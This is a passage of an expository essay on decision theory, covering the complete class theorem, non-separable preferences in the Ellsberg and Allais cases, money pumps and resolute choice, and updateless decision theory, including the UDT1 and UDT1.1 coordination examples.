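The theorems so far begin with a ranking of all possible lists. Demski describes another way to derive probabilities, the *complete class theorem* from statistics, which assumes only that an agent never passes up an option that is better in some world and worse in none. Demski prefers it to two better-known arguments, the Dutch book and the money pump, in which a bookmaker or trader drains money from an agent with incoherent beliefs or circular preferences, because those arguments depend on hypothetical exploiters. The complete class argument instead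 identifies a better option in the problem the agent actually faces.

His example has two worlds and three options, whose values in the first and second worlds are (1, 10), (2, 2) and (10, 1). If the first world has probability p, the expected values are 10 − 9p, 2 and 1 + 9p. The larger of the first and third is always at least 5.5, so (2, 2) does not maximize expected value under any prior. Yet neither of the other options is better than (2, 2) in both worlds.

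If the agent can toss a coin, it can choose (1, 10) on heads and (10, 1) on tails. This is worth 5.5 on average in each world, more than the 2 that (2, 2) gives. Any mixture that gives (1, 10) a chance between 1/9 and 8/9 is also better than (2, 2) in both worlds. Once the agent can randomise, the options that no other option improves on are (1, 10), (10, 1) and the mixtures of the two. Statisticians call such options *admissible*.

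If we plot the value in the first world against the value in the second, these admissible options form a straight line on which the two values add up to 11. Everything the agent can achieve is on or below this line, and anything better than a point on it is above. The line gives the two worlds equal weight, and rescaling the weights to add up to 1 gives a prior of one half for each world. Under that prior, every point on the line has expected value 5.5, and nothing achievable does better. Several separating lines are possible at a corner such as (1, 10), so that option is a best choice for every probability p of the first world from 0 to 1/2.

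The general proof has the same steps. With randomisation, the achievable lists of values form a convex set, which contains the line segment between any two of its points. The improvements on an admissible option form another convex set, and the two don't overlap. A standard theorem in geometry then guarantees that a flat surface, or hyperplane, separates them. The weights that define this surface can't be negative, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives a prior under which the option is best.

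Demski's first version also gives each world a probability of producing each observation. Assuming probabilities is odd in an argument for using them, so he makes observation errors part of the worlds themselves. If the temperature is zero, a world where the thermometer reads one is then different from a world where the thermometer reads zero.

He originally claimed that an option is admissible exactly when it is best under some prior that gives every world a positive probability. Jessica Taylor, commenting as jessicata, found a counterexample. An agent predicts the probability p that a coin lands heads, and loses (1 − p)² if it does and p² if it doesn't. (Her comment mistakenly swaps the two losses.) Predicting p = 0 is admissible, since every other prediction does worse on tails. But under a prior that gives heads any positive probability h, the best prediction is h, so p = 0 is best only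 for an agent that is certain of tails.

Demski agreed. He had assumed the weights were positive, but the geometrical theorem allows weights of zero. In the corrected version, any option that is best under a prior with no zeros is admissible, and any admissible option is best under some prior, possibly one with zeros. His post still states the second result as "if and only if", which is too strong. For example, an agent certain of the first world is indifferent between (10, 1) and (10, 0), so (10, 0) is among the best options under its prior even though it isn't admissible.

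Demski suspected that his original claim might still hold with finitely many actions, but didn't know how to prove it. It does, because the achievable set then has flat faces and finitely many corners, and a standard result about such shapes guarantees strictly positive weights for every admissible point. This result doesn't apply to Taylor's example because p can be any number between 0 and 1, which gives the set a curved edge.

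Her other, deeper objection is that although the theorem guarantees that some prior fits an admissible choice after the fact, the agent may have made that choice in some quite different way. Demski basically accepted this too. In his example, the prior of one half fits every point on the line equally well, so it can't explain why an agent picked one mixture over another. Since the theorem deals with one problem at a time, an agent could also make an admissible choice in each of two problems without any single prior fitting both.

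### Why the argument needs separate worlds

Each number in (1, 10) is the option's value in one world. Demski's formal setting includes a loss L(θ, a) for each world θ and action a, and he later weakens this to a preference ranking for each world. He remarks that the theorem doesn't depend on θ being a world the agent is uncertain about. The θs could equally be people with different preferences, which is how he connects the theorem to John Harsanyi's work on adding up people's utilities. Either way, each θ must have its own ranking, and the matching agent has no ranking for either of its worlds.

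The step from (2, 2) to (5.5, 5.5) also relies on separability, though less visibly, because 5.5 is an average over the coin. If a world specifies how every coin lands, the coin splits each of the two worlds into two, making four. The mixture is worth 1 and 10 in the two halves of the first world, and 10 and 1 in the two halves of the second. The middle option is worth 2 in all four, so the mixture is not an improvement in every world. An agent that cares only about its worst world prefers the middle option, because its worst value is 2 and the mixture's is 1.

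Demski later puts the coins inside the worlds so that he can stop assuming that mixtures come with known probabilities. He claims that the independence axiom then follows from admissibility, because some option improves on any violation. The post sketches this argument only briefly, and a commenter asked him to elaborate. To recover numerical utilities, he relies on a theorem from Marcus Pivato's *Additive representation of separable preferences over infinite products*, which covers only agents with separable preferences. So the complete class argument gives agents that already judge worlds one by one a reason to weigh them by a prior, but it doesn't show why an agent with a non-separable utility should start judging worlds that way.

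### Facts that depend on the agent

The argument can also fail for an agent with separable values if its payoffs depend on how it chooses. Suppose a predictor hands out the amounts in Demski's example, but pays nothing to an agent it expects to toss a coin. The even mixture is now worth (0, 0), so the option (2, 2) becomes admissible again, although it still doesn't maximize expected utility under any prior.

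Scott Garrabrant explains such cases by arguing that probabilities suit only facts that neither influence the agent nor are influenced by it. He borrows a term from physics and calls these facts "space-like separated" from the agent. The standard defence of Bayesian probability is that an agent with any other kind of belief could change its beliefs and predict better in every world. Garrabrant argues that this defence assumes the facts don't depend on what the agent believes. He uses "past" to mean what influences the agent and "future" to mean what the agent influences, whatever the date. The agent observes its past, so it doesn't need probabilities there. The agent partly determines its future, so the defence doesn't apply there.

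His example of a fact in the agent's future is the sentence "You assign probability less than 1/2 to this sentence." Assigning it 0.3 makes it true, so 0.3 is too low, and assigning it 0.7 makes it false, so 0.7 is too high. With the squared penalty from Taylor's example, the agent does best by answering 1/2, which makes the sentence false and gives a penalty of 1/4. A lower answer wouldn't reduce the penalty, because the sentence would then be true.

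One critic objected that most future events, such as the date on which the Sun will engulf the Earth, are unaffected by anyone's beliefs. The objection doesn't apply to Garrabrant's definition, under which that date isn't in the agent's future. But an ordinary person does face few problem cases, because he has little influence on most of what he is uncertain about. An agent surrounded by accurate predictors faces many more.

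Slepnev doubted that probabilities are as useful as Garrabrant and Demski thought. In the comments on Demski's post, he pointed to the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a person may wake more than once without remembering the earlier times. The coin toss in that problem is space-like separated from her, so on Garrabrant's account a probability should suit it, but it can have different "probabilities" depending on her utility over combined outcomes. If this is right, lack of influence isn't enough to give a fact a definite probability.

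Demski replied that this was worth understanding but didn't settle the matter. He thought the justification would still be that the agent avoids passing up improvements, whether it has probabilities, a caring measure or a raw utility that reduces to neither. This was the kind of justification Garrabrant had challenged. Demski wanted to know whether the complete class theorem makes sense in a logical setting with sentences that refer to themselves. Slepnev called this a great question but said he had only a vague idea. In Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, one can learn that a sentence is true, so a theory built on it already updates. He suspected that updateless reasoning might need a replacement for ordinary first-order logic, but had no idea what it would look like.

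### One prior, one lottery

A simpler reason to doubt that an updateless agent's utility must split into probabilities and values is that the agent never revises its prior. The independence axiom links preferences between lotteries with different probabilities, but this agent's probabilities stay the same, and its choice of policy determines only the prizes. If the prior contains one fair coin, the agent chooses what happens on heads and what happens on tails, each with probability one half. It never has to choose between lotteries that give the same prizes at odds of one to three, so it has no evident need to make its preferences at those odds consistent with the ones it acts on.

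Adding more coins doesn't change this. A second coin divides each world in two, so the agent assigns a prize to each of four worlds, each with probability one quarter. Requiring it to treat the second coin's results separately applies the sure-thing principle again, and the principle needs its own defence. The natural defence is that what would have happened on tails has no bearing on how good things are on heads. Many people find that obvious, but the matching agent disagrees. Because the disagreement is about what matters, a fixed prior gives no grounds for calling the agent incoherent.

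## Preferences that do not split, and acting on them after learning something

The matching agent is artificial, but economists and philosophers have long argued about people whose preferences have the same structure. They mostly discuss three cases: a mother who wants to be fair, a gambler who dislikes unknown odds, and a gambler who is bothered by what he might have won.

### A mother with one treat

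Mark Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989) describes a mother who has one treat and two children, here called Ann and Ben. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either of them outright. With one world for heads and one for tails, she ranks (Ann, Ann) and (Ben, Ben) equally and prefers (Ann, Ben) to both. Her preferences are the reverse of the matching agent's, and the proof that no sum can represent the matching agent's preferences also works for hers once it is reversed.

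Peter Diamond used a similar example in 1967 against John Harsanyi's utilitarianism, on which giving the good to one person, giving it to the other and tossing a coin are all equally good. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain the preference for the coin by the value of chances. By a chance they mean an objective probability, as opposed to someone's degree of belief. On their account, half a chance of the treat can be worth more to a child than half the treat's value. For example, suppose a chance p is worth √p, so that

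U = √(Ann's chance) + √(Ben's chance),

where each child's chance is the total probability of the worlds in which that child gets the treat. Giving it to Ann outright is worth 1 + 0 = 1, and tossing the coin is worth 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41. This U needs the whole list, because each child simply gets the treat or doesn't in any one world. Bradley and Stefánsson claim only that such a preference is permissible. Someone who doesn't care about equal chances makes no mistake either.

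### Betting on an urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A gambler can bet on the colour of a ball drawn from it.

| The bet wins on | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | $33.33 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | $33.33 |
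| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | $66.67 |

Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". This violates the sure-thing principle. The two bets in each pair pay the same amount on yellow (nothing in the first pair, $100 in the second), so what happens on yellow shouldn't affect the choice between red and black.

Maxmin expected utility, a rule that Dillenberger and Segal (2015) credit to Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989), produces this pattern. The agent has a set of priors instead of one, and it values each option at its lowest expected utility across the set. The last column of the table applies the rule with one prior for each possible number of black balls from 0 to 60, and with utility equal to money. The pattern also holds without the extreme priors. If the gambler is sure that between 20 and 40 balls are black, red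 still beats black by $33.33 to $22.22, and "black or yellow" beats "red or yellow" by $66.67 to $55.56.

We can also write the rule as a utility over combined outcomes. If a bet pays r on red, b on black and y on yellow, the worst prior makes all 60 unknown balls the colour that pays less, so

U(r, b, y) = ⅓ × r + ⅔ × min(b, y).

The set of priors no longer appears. The red world has its own term, but the black and yellow worlds share one, so neither has a separate weight.

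This gambler also benefits from tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on black or on yellow. The toss gives him a one-third chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so it is worth $33.33 to him, while a bet on black alone or yellow alone is worth nothing. Bradley and Stefánsson see the same motive here as in the mother, a wish to even out chances, though hers is to even them out between children and his is to even them out between the possible contents of the urn.

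### Nothing when there might have been a million

The economist Maurice Allais published his example in 1953. It has four lotteries, each with a hundred tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Lottery 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Lottery 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

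Many people prefer lottery 1 to lottery 2, and lottery 4 to lottery 3. No utility function u on single outcomes gives both preferences. The advantage of lottery 2 over lottery 1 is

0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u($0) − 0.11 × u($1 million),

and the advantage of lottery 4 over lottery 3 is the same expression.

Bradley and Stefánsson's *Counterfactual desirability* (2015) explains the pattern by letting the value of what happens depend on what might have happened. Drawing ticket 1 in lottery 2, where all the other tickets win, may be worse than drawing it in lottery 4, where most tickets win nothing. Suppose the three prizes are worth 0, 1 and 1.3, and winning nothing is worth 5 less if most tickets would have won. Lottery 1 is then worth 1 and lottery 2 is worth 0.97, while lottery 3 is worth 0.11 and lottery 4 is worth 0.13. The article extends Richard Jeffrey's decision theory to cover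 such preferences and shows that someone who has them can still maximise a quantity it calls desirability. It also argues that the conditions for desirability to be an ordinary expected utility imply very implausible principles about belief.

A combined outcome specifies what the chosen policy gives in each world, but not what the rejected options would have given. Someone who draws ticket 1 in lottery 2 may be disappointed because the other 99 tickets won, and U can represent that. He may also regret having turned down a guaranteed million, but he would not feel that regret if lottery 2 had been the only one available. To represent it, we would have to include the rejected options in the outcomes.

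### Redescribing the outcomes

The philosopher John Broome argues that people like the mother don't violate the axioms, because we have described their outcomes too coarsely. Ann getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Ann getting it because her mother picked her. If the first is better, the toss is better in both worlds, and a separable utility can represent the mother's preferences. Elliott Thornley makes the same point about the Allais paradox in the comments on *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 LessWrong post that argues for dropping the axiom. He says that $0 with extra disappointment is a different outcome from $0.

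Another commenter suggested a way to test the reply. The money would go to a charity, and the person choosing would never learn how much it got. Nobody would then be disappointed, so if people still chose lotteries 1 and 4, disappointment couldn't be the explanation. Thornley liked the idea but knew of no such study. One reader said he would still choose lotteries 1 and 4, because a charity with little money would suffer badly from getting nothing.

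Redescription is too permissive because it can make any utility function U on lists separable. If the description of what happens in each world includes the whole list, the first world's term can be U of that list and every other world's term can be zero. The utility is then a sum with one term per world, so even the matching agent is separable. The 2026 post makes a similar complaint about independence. If outcomes may include anything, no behaviour could violate the axiom, so it can't be used to show that a choice is irrational.

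The sum also can't be used to find probabilities, because the method in the previous section compares the effect of the same change of outcome in different worlds. If each outcome includes the whole list, it occurs in only one list, and there is nothing to compare. Less extreme redescriptions still require ranking the nonsensical acts that critics of Savage complain about. For example, the mother would have to rank an act on which Ann gets the treat "after a toss that Ben might have won" whether the coin lands heads or tails.

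So the reply needs a limit on what may enter the description. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of expected utility theory, proposes that two outcomes count as the same exactly when rationality requires everyone to be indifferent between them. This gives the axioms some content again, but we can apply them only after deciding which concerns are reasonable. The mother obeys the axioms if she is allowed to care about fair tosses, because her richer outcomes are then legitimate. The matching agent violates them if it is not allowed to care whether the worlds match. In both cases the verdict depends mostly on what we allow the agent to care about, and the axioms add little.

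### After the coin lands

The mother tosses her coin and it lands heads, so the treat should go to Ann. If the mother now updates, she compares giving Ann the treat, worth 1, with another toss, worth 1.41, so she tosses again. Whatever the result, she faces the same comparison, so she keeps tossing and nobody gets the treat.

A mother who considers the combined outcome evaluates each policy by its effects in both worlds. If she tosses again after heads but not after tails, Ann gets the treat with probability 1/4 and Ben with probability 3/4. That policy is worth 0.50 + 0.87 = 1.37, less than the 1.41 for a single toss, so after heads she gives Ann the treat. Bradley and Stefánsson solve the puzzle in the same way, pointing out that a second toss would favour the child who lost the first. The mother could also plan from the start to toss twice whatever happens. That would be just as fair as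 tossing once, so she is indifferent between the two plans unless the second toss is even slightly inconvenient, in which case she prefers to toss once.

The harder case adds a third child, Cat. The mother can give Cat the whole treat or toss a coin between Ann and Ben, which wastes a tenth of the treat. If waste reduces the value in proportion, the toss is worth 0.9 × 1.41 = 1.27, and giving the treat to Cat is worth 1. But once the coin has landed, one child gets the treat for certain either way, and giving it to Cat avoids the waste. A mother who expects to reason this way later won't toss the coin.

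Bradley and Stefánsson think this is too pessimistic, since people often use coins to treat each other fairly. If having a chance is a benefit in itself, giving the treat to Cat after the toss takes that benefit away from Ann and Ben. Considering the combined outcome leads to the same conclusion. If the policy is to toss the coin and then give Cat the treat regardless, Cat's chance is 1 and the others' is 0, so the policy is worth no more than giving Cat the treat outright. The mother should give the winner what is left of the treat.

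### What the agent has to remember

After making an observation, an agent can still choose what is best for the whole list by holding fixed what its policy gives in the other worlds and picking the action that maximizes U. If U is separable and each world depends on one choice, the other worlds' terms are constants and the agent can forget them. Otherwise it has to remember something about them. For example, the mother needs to know how likely each child was to get the treat if the coin had landed the other way.

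The gambler at the urn needs to remember what his bet would have paid on yellow, because that payment affects his choice even after he learns that the ball isn't yellow. Suppose someone draws the ball and tells him it isn't yellow before he chooses between red and black. If yellow would have paid nothing, red is worth $33.33 by his formula and black is worth nothing, so he should bet on red. If yellow would have paid $100, red is still worth $33.33 but black is worth $66.67, so he should bet on black.

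Updating each of his priors gives a different answer. With b black balls in the urn, the chance of red is now 30/(30 + b), which is at least 1/3. The chance of black is b/(30 + b), which could be zero. He therefore bets on red in both cases, even though he had planned to bet on black in the second.

In this case Bradley and Stefánsson side with the gambler who updates. At the start, a bet on "black or yellow" has a known two-thirds chance of winning. After he learns that the ball isn't yellow, a bet on black has an unknown chance, anywhere from zero to two thirds. If he wanted a known chance, sticking to the plan no longer gives him one. They would instead give up *reduction*, the assumption that a plan carried out in stages is worth the same as a single choice with the same payments. Someone who knows that information is coming is in a different situation from someone who must choose without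 it.

This treatment of the two cases seems reasonable, and it exposes a weakness in writing the worst-case rule as a utility over lists. The mother's toss gave Ben a real chance, and that remains true after he loses. The gambler's caution looks more like a way of coping with ignorance, which he would apply again as he learns more. If he valued whole lists by the formula above, he would stick to his plan, but few people who dislike unknown odds would accept that formula as a description of what they want.

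Another solution is to choose the set of priors so that updating and planning agree. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) describe one such condition, rectangularity, which Epstein and Schneider introduced in 2003. It lets an agent work backwards from the last choice. Roughly, the set must contain every combination of a possible chance of the first event with a possible chance of what follows it. For Ellsberg's urn, the chance that the ball isn't yellow lies between 1/3 and 1, and so does the chance of red if it isn't yellow. If these can be combined freely, the overall chance of red can be anything from 1/9 to 1, although the gambler knows it is 1/3. With the larger set, a bet on "black or yellow" is worth nothing and one on "red or yellow" is worth $33.33. The gambler now favours red in both pairs, so he is consistent, but he no longer has the preferences that the rule was meant to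 explain.

### Money pumps

Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that two conditions on choices over time imply the independence axiom. *Dynamic consistency* requires an agent to carry out the plan it chose at the start. *Consequentialism* (not the ethical theory) requires each choice to depend only on what can still happen. An agent that violates independence must break at least one of these conditions, and critics argue that somebody could exploit such an agent.

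*Money-Pump Arguments* describes a gambler who prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, because he doesn't want to risk getting nothing. But he also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since he may get nothing either way. Suppose he holds a ticket for a two-stage lottery. He has a two-in-three chance of passing the first stage, and if he passes, a coin toss decides whether he wins $3 million. His overall chance of winning is therefore one in three.

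A trader announces that if he passes the first stage, she will offer him $1 million in place of the toss. He knows he would accept, so his ticket now amounts to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which he likes less than the original lottery. So he pays her a small fee to withdraw the offer. He ends up with the original lottery minus the fee, and he could have kept that lottery for free by planning to turn down the million.

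The mother can be exploited in the same way. She would rather give Ben a full treat than give Ann a slightly smaller one, but she would rather toss a coin between these two outcomes than give Ben the full treat for certain. Suppose a trader offers to replace Ann's smaller treat with a full one for Ben whenever Ann wins the toss. A mother who looks only at what can still happen will accept the offer, and she will pay beforehand to prevent it.

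The argument works best against people who strictly reverse their preference, as the gambler does. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* acknowledges that the versions of independence strong enough for expected utility theory need notably stronger assumptions. In Gustafsson's book, these assumptions include that the agent can compare all options and that its preferences are transitive.

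Machina responds by giving up consequentialism. He argues that a risk someone has borne is gone in the sense that they have consumed it, but it is still relevant. Edward McClennen also gives up consequentialism with *resolute choice*, from his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. A resolute agent picks the best plan for the whole decision and carries it out without reconsidering. The resolute gambler turns down the million and pays no fee.

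An updateless agent does much the same, but it also follows the plan it would have made if it never actually made one.

Gustafsson rejects both answers because he thinks that whether a choice is rational can't depend on branches the agent can no longer reach. In an online exchange about a similar proposal for agents who can't compare all their options, he says that even if an agent remembers perfectly what it could have chosen earlier, this gives it no reason to rule anything out now. Thornley summarises the book's case against resolute choice as a dilemma. The resolute agent either acts against the preferences it has at the time, which seems irrational, or changes its preferences to fit the plan, which doesn't defend its original preferences.

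An agent with a utility over combined outcomes can escape the dilemma. It ranks lists by the same U before and after the observation, so it never acts against its preferences or changes them. This works only if, after the observation, the agent still cares about worlds it knows are not actual. Gustafsson's principle rules out acting on that concern, but someone who shares the mother's sense of fairness has little reason to accept the principle.

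### The debate of 2026

*On The Independence Axiom* compares the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried to prove for two thousand years before finding consistent geometries without it. According to the post, Hammond's theorem shows that independence is sufficient for avoiding exploitation but not necessary, since an agent can also avoid it by giving up consequentialism and carrying out its plans. The post first claimed that a *sophisticated* agent, which predicts its later choices and plans around them, is also safe. Thornley pointed out that such an agent can still pay for something it could have kept for free, as the gambler with the ticket does, and the author added a note accepting the correction.

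The post then argues that we should drop the independence axiom. It defends the usual choices in the Allais and Ellsberg cases and appeals to ergodicity economics, a research programme in which agents maximise the long-run growth rate of their wealth. One commenter agreed that an agent can drop independence without being exploited, but found no good reason in the post to do so. Agents who obey independence also stick to their plans, so a growth-maximising agent sticking to its plan is not evidence against the axiom. The post would need a case where the agent keeps to a plan that it would reject if it considered only what could still happen.

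The same commenter thought the argument about Allais was backwards. The post says that a large safety net lets people take more risk with the rest, but in Allais's example people are more cautious when 89 of the tickets guarantee a million. Both objections are correct. The commenter also argued that anyone who gives up consequentialism passes up a choice that would better satisfy their preferences in their current circumstances. This is less convincing, since it assumes that preferences concern only current circumstances. When the mother gives Ann the treat, no other choice would better satisfy the mother's preferences.

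Another objection was that the growth-maximising agent may not violate independence. When gains and losses multiply its wealth, it chooses like an expected utility maximiser whose utility is the logarithm of wealth. The author replied that the two choose differently when gains and losses add to wealth instead. The critic answered that their choices are still nearly the same when each bet is small compared with total wealth.

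The post connects to updateless decision theory through a 2022 comment by Scott Garrabrant, who wrote that every argument for utility he knows of assumes that, after an observation, "you stop caring about the possible worlds where that observation went differently". The post concludes that research on updatelessness and on ergodicity economics both support dropping independence. This overstates what updatelessness shows. An updateless agent with an ordinary separable utility already pays Omega in counterfactual mugging. Updatelessness removes one argument for independence, that worlds stop mattering once they are ruled out, but gives no reason to violate it.

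Wei Dai replied that UDT came partly from asking what happens without the independence axiom, which he had already questioned in his 2009 post on agents that don't know where they are. Nesov pointed out in the comments that the problem extends to other kinds of uncertainty, and Wei Dai wrote up UDT two months later. That write-up used expected utility as a placeholder for handling uncertainty about mathematics, and as far as he knows, nobody has replaced it yet.

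### One agent or several

Anthony DiGiovanni questions whether a rational agent has to avoid losses over time. He builds on the philosopher Brian Hedden's *time-slice rationality* (2015), which treats a person now and the same person later as separate decision-makers with different evidence. They may need to coordinate, as two people might, but neither has to do what the other planned. If their choices together lead to a guaranteed loss, each may still have chosen rationally.

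DiGiovanni's main example is Transparent Newcomb. A predictor puts $1 million in a large transparent box if it expects the agent to take only that box and leave a second box containing a smaller sum. Before seeing the boxes, the agent wants to be someone who takes only the large one. Once it sees the million, it gets more by taking both. DiGiovanni agrees that the earlier self should bind the later one if it can, but thinks that merely intending to take one box does not do this. One objection is that the later self is choosing a policy, and that taking one box is the best policy. He replies that it is best only under the prior, which the later self no longer has because it can see the money. Judging the policy by that prior therefore assumes that updateless choice is correct.

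He adds that people sometimes use updateless arguments where no earlier self could have made a commitment. For example, nobody existed to make one before knowing whether they would exist.

This is a serious objection to paying Omega if the agent cares only about its own money in the actual world. It is much weaker against the mother. After the coin lands heads, she can still care that Ben had a real chance, so giving Ann the treat is the best choice by her current preferences, without any obligation to her earlier self. The objection is stronger against the gambler at the urn, because his reason for betting on black depends on a set of priors that he has since revised.

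A defender of updateless choice can view an agent as a collection of choices with a shared purpose, and hold that good advice to a single agent shouldn't set its choices against each other. One way to make this precise is to require that the agent's policy be *Pareto-optimal* across its choices, meaning that no other policy is better from the standpoint of at least one choice without being worse from the standpoint of another. The mother who keeps tossing fails this test because nobody ever gets the treat, and after every toss she would have been better off handing it over.

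In the symmetric variant, where Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin falls, refusing both times fails the test, because paying both times leaves the agent richer however the coin lands. In the original problem, paying is worse for an agent that has seen tails and cares only about the world it is actually in, so it can refuse without failing the test or being in conflict with itself.

On DiGiovanni's view, even the symmetric case involves two agents who fail to coordinate. The agent who sees heads can't raise its own winnings by paying, because its payment affects only what happens on tails, and vice versa. Each would like the other to pay, but if they are separate agents, both can rationally refuse and end up with nothing. We can call this a mistake only if we judge the two choices together.

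When the worlds offer different things, judging their outcomes together requires weights for comparing a gain in one world with a loss in another. An agent that has already updated no longer has these weights, so an updateless agent needs to keep a prior, or some other ranking of whole lists of outcomes, in addition to its current beliefs. If it had no earlier self that could have held such a ranking, it isn't clear where the ranking should come from.

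## Choosing one answer at a time or a whole policy

An agent that can rank whole lists of outcomes still has to turn the ranking into actions. UDT1, Wei Dai's first version of updateless decision theory, chooses the best answer to the observation the agent has just received. His revision, UDT1.1, chooses the best whole policy and then gives the answer that policy assigns to the observation. The two procedures can lead to different actions. Wei Dai had assumed they wouldn't, until he found a problem in 2010 where they do.

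The difference shows up in problems with joint consequences. The simplest are common-interest problems, in which all the choosers have the same utility function, so no one can gain by cheating.

### Wei Dai's coordination problem

Omega copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy learns its own number and then chooses option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing otherwise. Suppose the agent cares about the total the two copies receive. The agent has four possible policies.

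| Policy | Copy 1 answers | Copy 2 answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | A | A | $0 |
| AB | A | B | $20 |
| BA | B | A | $20 |
| BB | B | B | $0 |

Copy 1, running UDT1, receives the input 1 and can answer A or B. Its mathematical intuition M gives probability p that copy 2 answers B if copy 1 answers A, and probability q that copy 2 answers A if copy 1 answers B. Answering A is therefore worth $20 × p, and answering B is worth $20 × q. But as the LessWrong post *Functional Side Effects* points out, every reason for the program to return A on input 1 is also a reason for it to return A on input 2. If M fully accounts for this, p and q are both zero and the two answers tie. Copy 2 faces the same tie, so if the program breaks ties alphabetically, both copies answer A and get nothing.

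Ignoring the connection between the copies doesn't help. If M gives the other copy even odds of answering A or B, each answer is worth $10, so the answers tie again and both copies still answer A.

In McAllister's definition, UDT1.1 begins with a calculation that doesn't use the input, so each copy evaluates the four policies before considering its number. AB and BA tie at $20, and both copies select AB by the alphabetical rule. Each copy then applies AB to its number, so copy 1 answers A and copy 2 answers B. The rule that made UDT1 fail causes no problem here because the agent uses it to choose between policies rather than answers.

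A designer could make UDT1 succeed by giving it a suitable M. Suppose M assigns probability 1 to copy 1 answering A and copy 2 answering B, and treats neither copy's choice as affecting the other's. Copy 1 then expects $20 from A and nothing from B, copy 2 expects the reverse, and both are right. But an M with the opposite assignment would work equally well, and nothing in the problem favours either one. M is supposed to be a general method for estimating what programs will do, so a designer who picks a version that happens to work has solved the problem for the agent.

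A single agent with a non-separable utility can run into the same difficulty. The mother with one treat wants to give it to a different child on heads than on tails. If she sees heads and looks only for the best response to heads, she has to guess what she would have done on tails, and the same reasoning might have led her to the same child. She avoids the guess by choosing a policy, such as Ann on heads and Ben on tails. Reasoning the same way both times works for the matching agent because it makes the two answers agree, which is what that agent wants.

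*Functional Side Effects* nevertheless defends UDT1. It objects that a copy using UDT1.1 acts as if it completely controlled the other copy's answer, which is a bad assumption if the copies might want different things. For example, copy 1 might die if the letters match and copy 2 might die if they differ. The post's author would then choose at random, so that the other copy couldn't take advantage of him. He suggests that each copy instead look for a way of reaching its answer that has the right side effect on the other copy's answer, such as deciding to run UDT1.1. A commenter had proposed a similar idea, called "UDT2", in which the agent chooses which other program to turn into.

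Another commenter replied that UDT1.1 doesn't need to assume any control. Each copy of the agent stores its number unread and then chooses a policy. The copies choose the same policy because they are doing the same calculation. If reading the number would change what the agent wants, that is a further reason to choose the policy first. The two eventually agreed that UDT1.1 works as long as the "input" includes only what the agent hasn't yet processed. Anything it has already processed belongs to its program and may have changed its probabilities or utilities. If Omega announces the numbers before explaining the game, and the copies have already taken them in, they may no longer be doing the same calculation.

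### Two button games

Slepnev separates the two versions more sharply by replacing M with proofs in *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* and the comments below it. On observing X, his UDT1 looks for provable statements of the form "if all my instances that observe X take action a, the utility is u", while his UDT1.1 looks for ones of the form "if all my instances follow policy π, the utility is u". Both act on the statement with the highest utility.

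He compares two games in which Alice and Bob run the same program in separate rooms, each with buttons numbered 1 and 2. In one game, each player wins $100 if both press button 1, $200 if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. Since Alice and Bob make the same observation, a statement about every instance of the program that makes that observation covers them both. UDT1 can therefore prove that pressing button 2 leads to $200, so it presses button 2.

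In the other game, the experimenter tells each of them which button to press, and the two instructions may differ. If both obey, each wins $500. If only one obeys, each wins $100, and if neither does, they win nothing. Obeying is therefore better for Alice whatever Bob does. But if her instruction is to press 1, her UDT1 program would have to prove that the prize is $500 if everyone with this instruction presses 1. It can't, because Bob may have the other instruction, and the statement doesn't specify what he does then. UDT1.1 can consider the policy of pressing whichever button the experimenter names, and can prove that it leads to $500.

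UDT1 fails here partly because it looks only for exact utilities. It is easy to prove that obeying brings at least $100 and disobeying at most $100, so a program that could act on such bounds would obey. Slepnev's variant of Wei Dai's problem is a more convincing example. In it, both copies prefer AB to BA, for example because AB pays them $12 each instead of $10. This breaks the tie between the best policies, but copy 1 still can't prove what happens if it answers A, because that depends on copy 2. Bounds don't help either, since each answer could lead to a prize or to nothing.

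Abram Demski disagreed with Slepnev about what UDT1.1 adds. Demski thought agents using UDT1 could end up in a poor *Nash equilibrium*, which is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. He thought UDT1.1 selects the best equilibrium. Slepnev thought UDT1.1 lets agents reach equilibria that UDT1 can't reach. His game with prizes of $100 and $200 has two equilibria without randomisation, and UDT1 finds the better one. The game with instructions has only one equilibrium, which UDT1 misses.

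Demski replied that UDT1 gets the $200 only by assuming that Alice's and Bob's choices are correlated. If Alice instead treats Bob's choice as independent of hers and thinks he will press 1 with probability r, button 1 is worth $100 × r and button 2 is worth $200 × (1 − r), so she presses 1 if r is above 2/3. In the game with instructions, Demski thought UDT1 would obey unless it believed that obeying made the other player less likely to obey. But even that belief couldn't make disobeying better, because obeying always brings at least $100, the most that disobeying can bring.

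Slepnev concluded that he and Demski had different versions of UDT1 in mind, since Demski's estimates probabilities and his own looks for proofs. He accepted that the difference between UDT1 and UDT1.1 might be less clear with probabilities, and thought the only way to find out was to formalise mathematical intuition.

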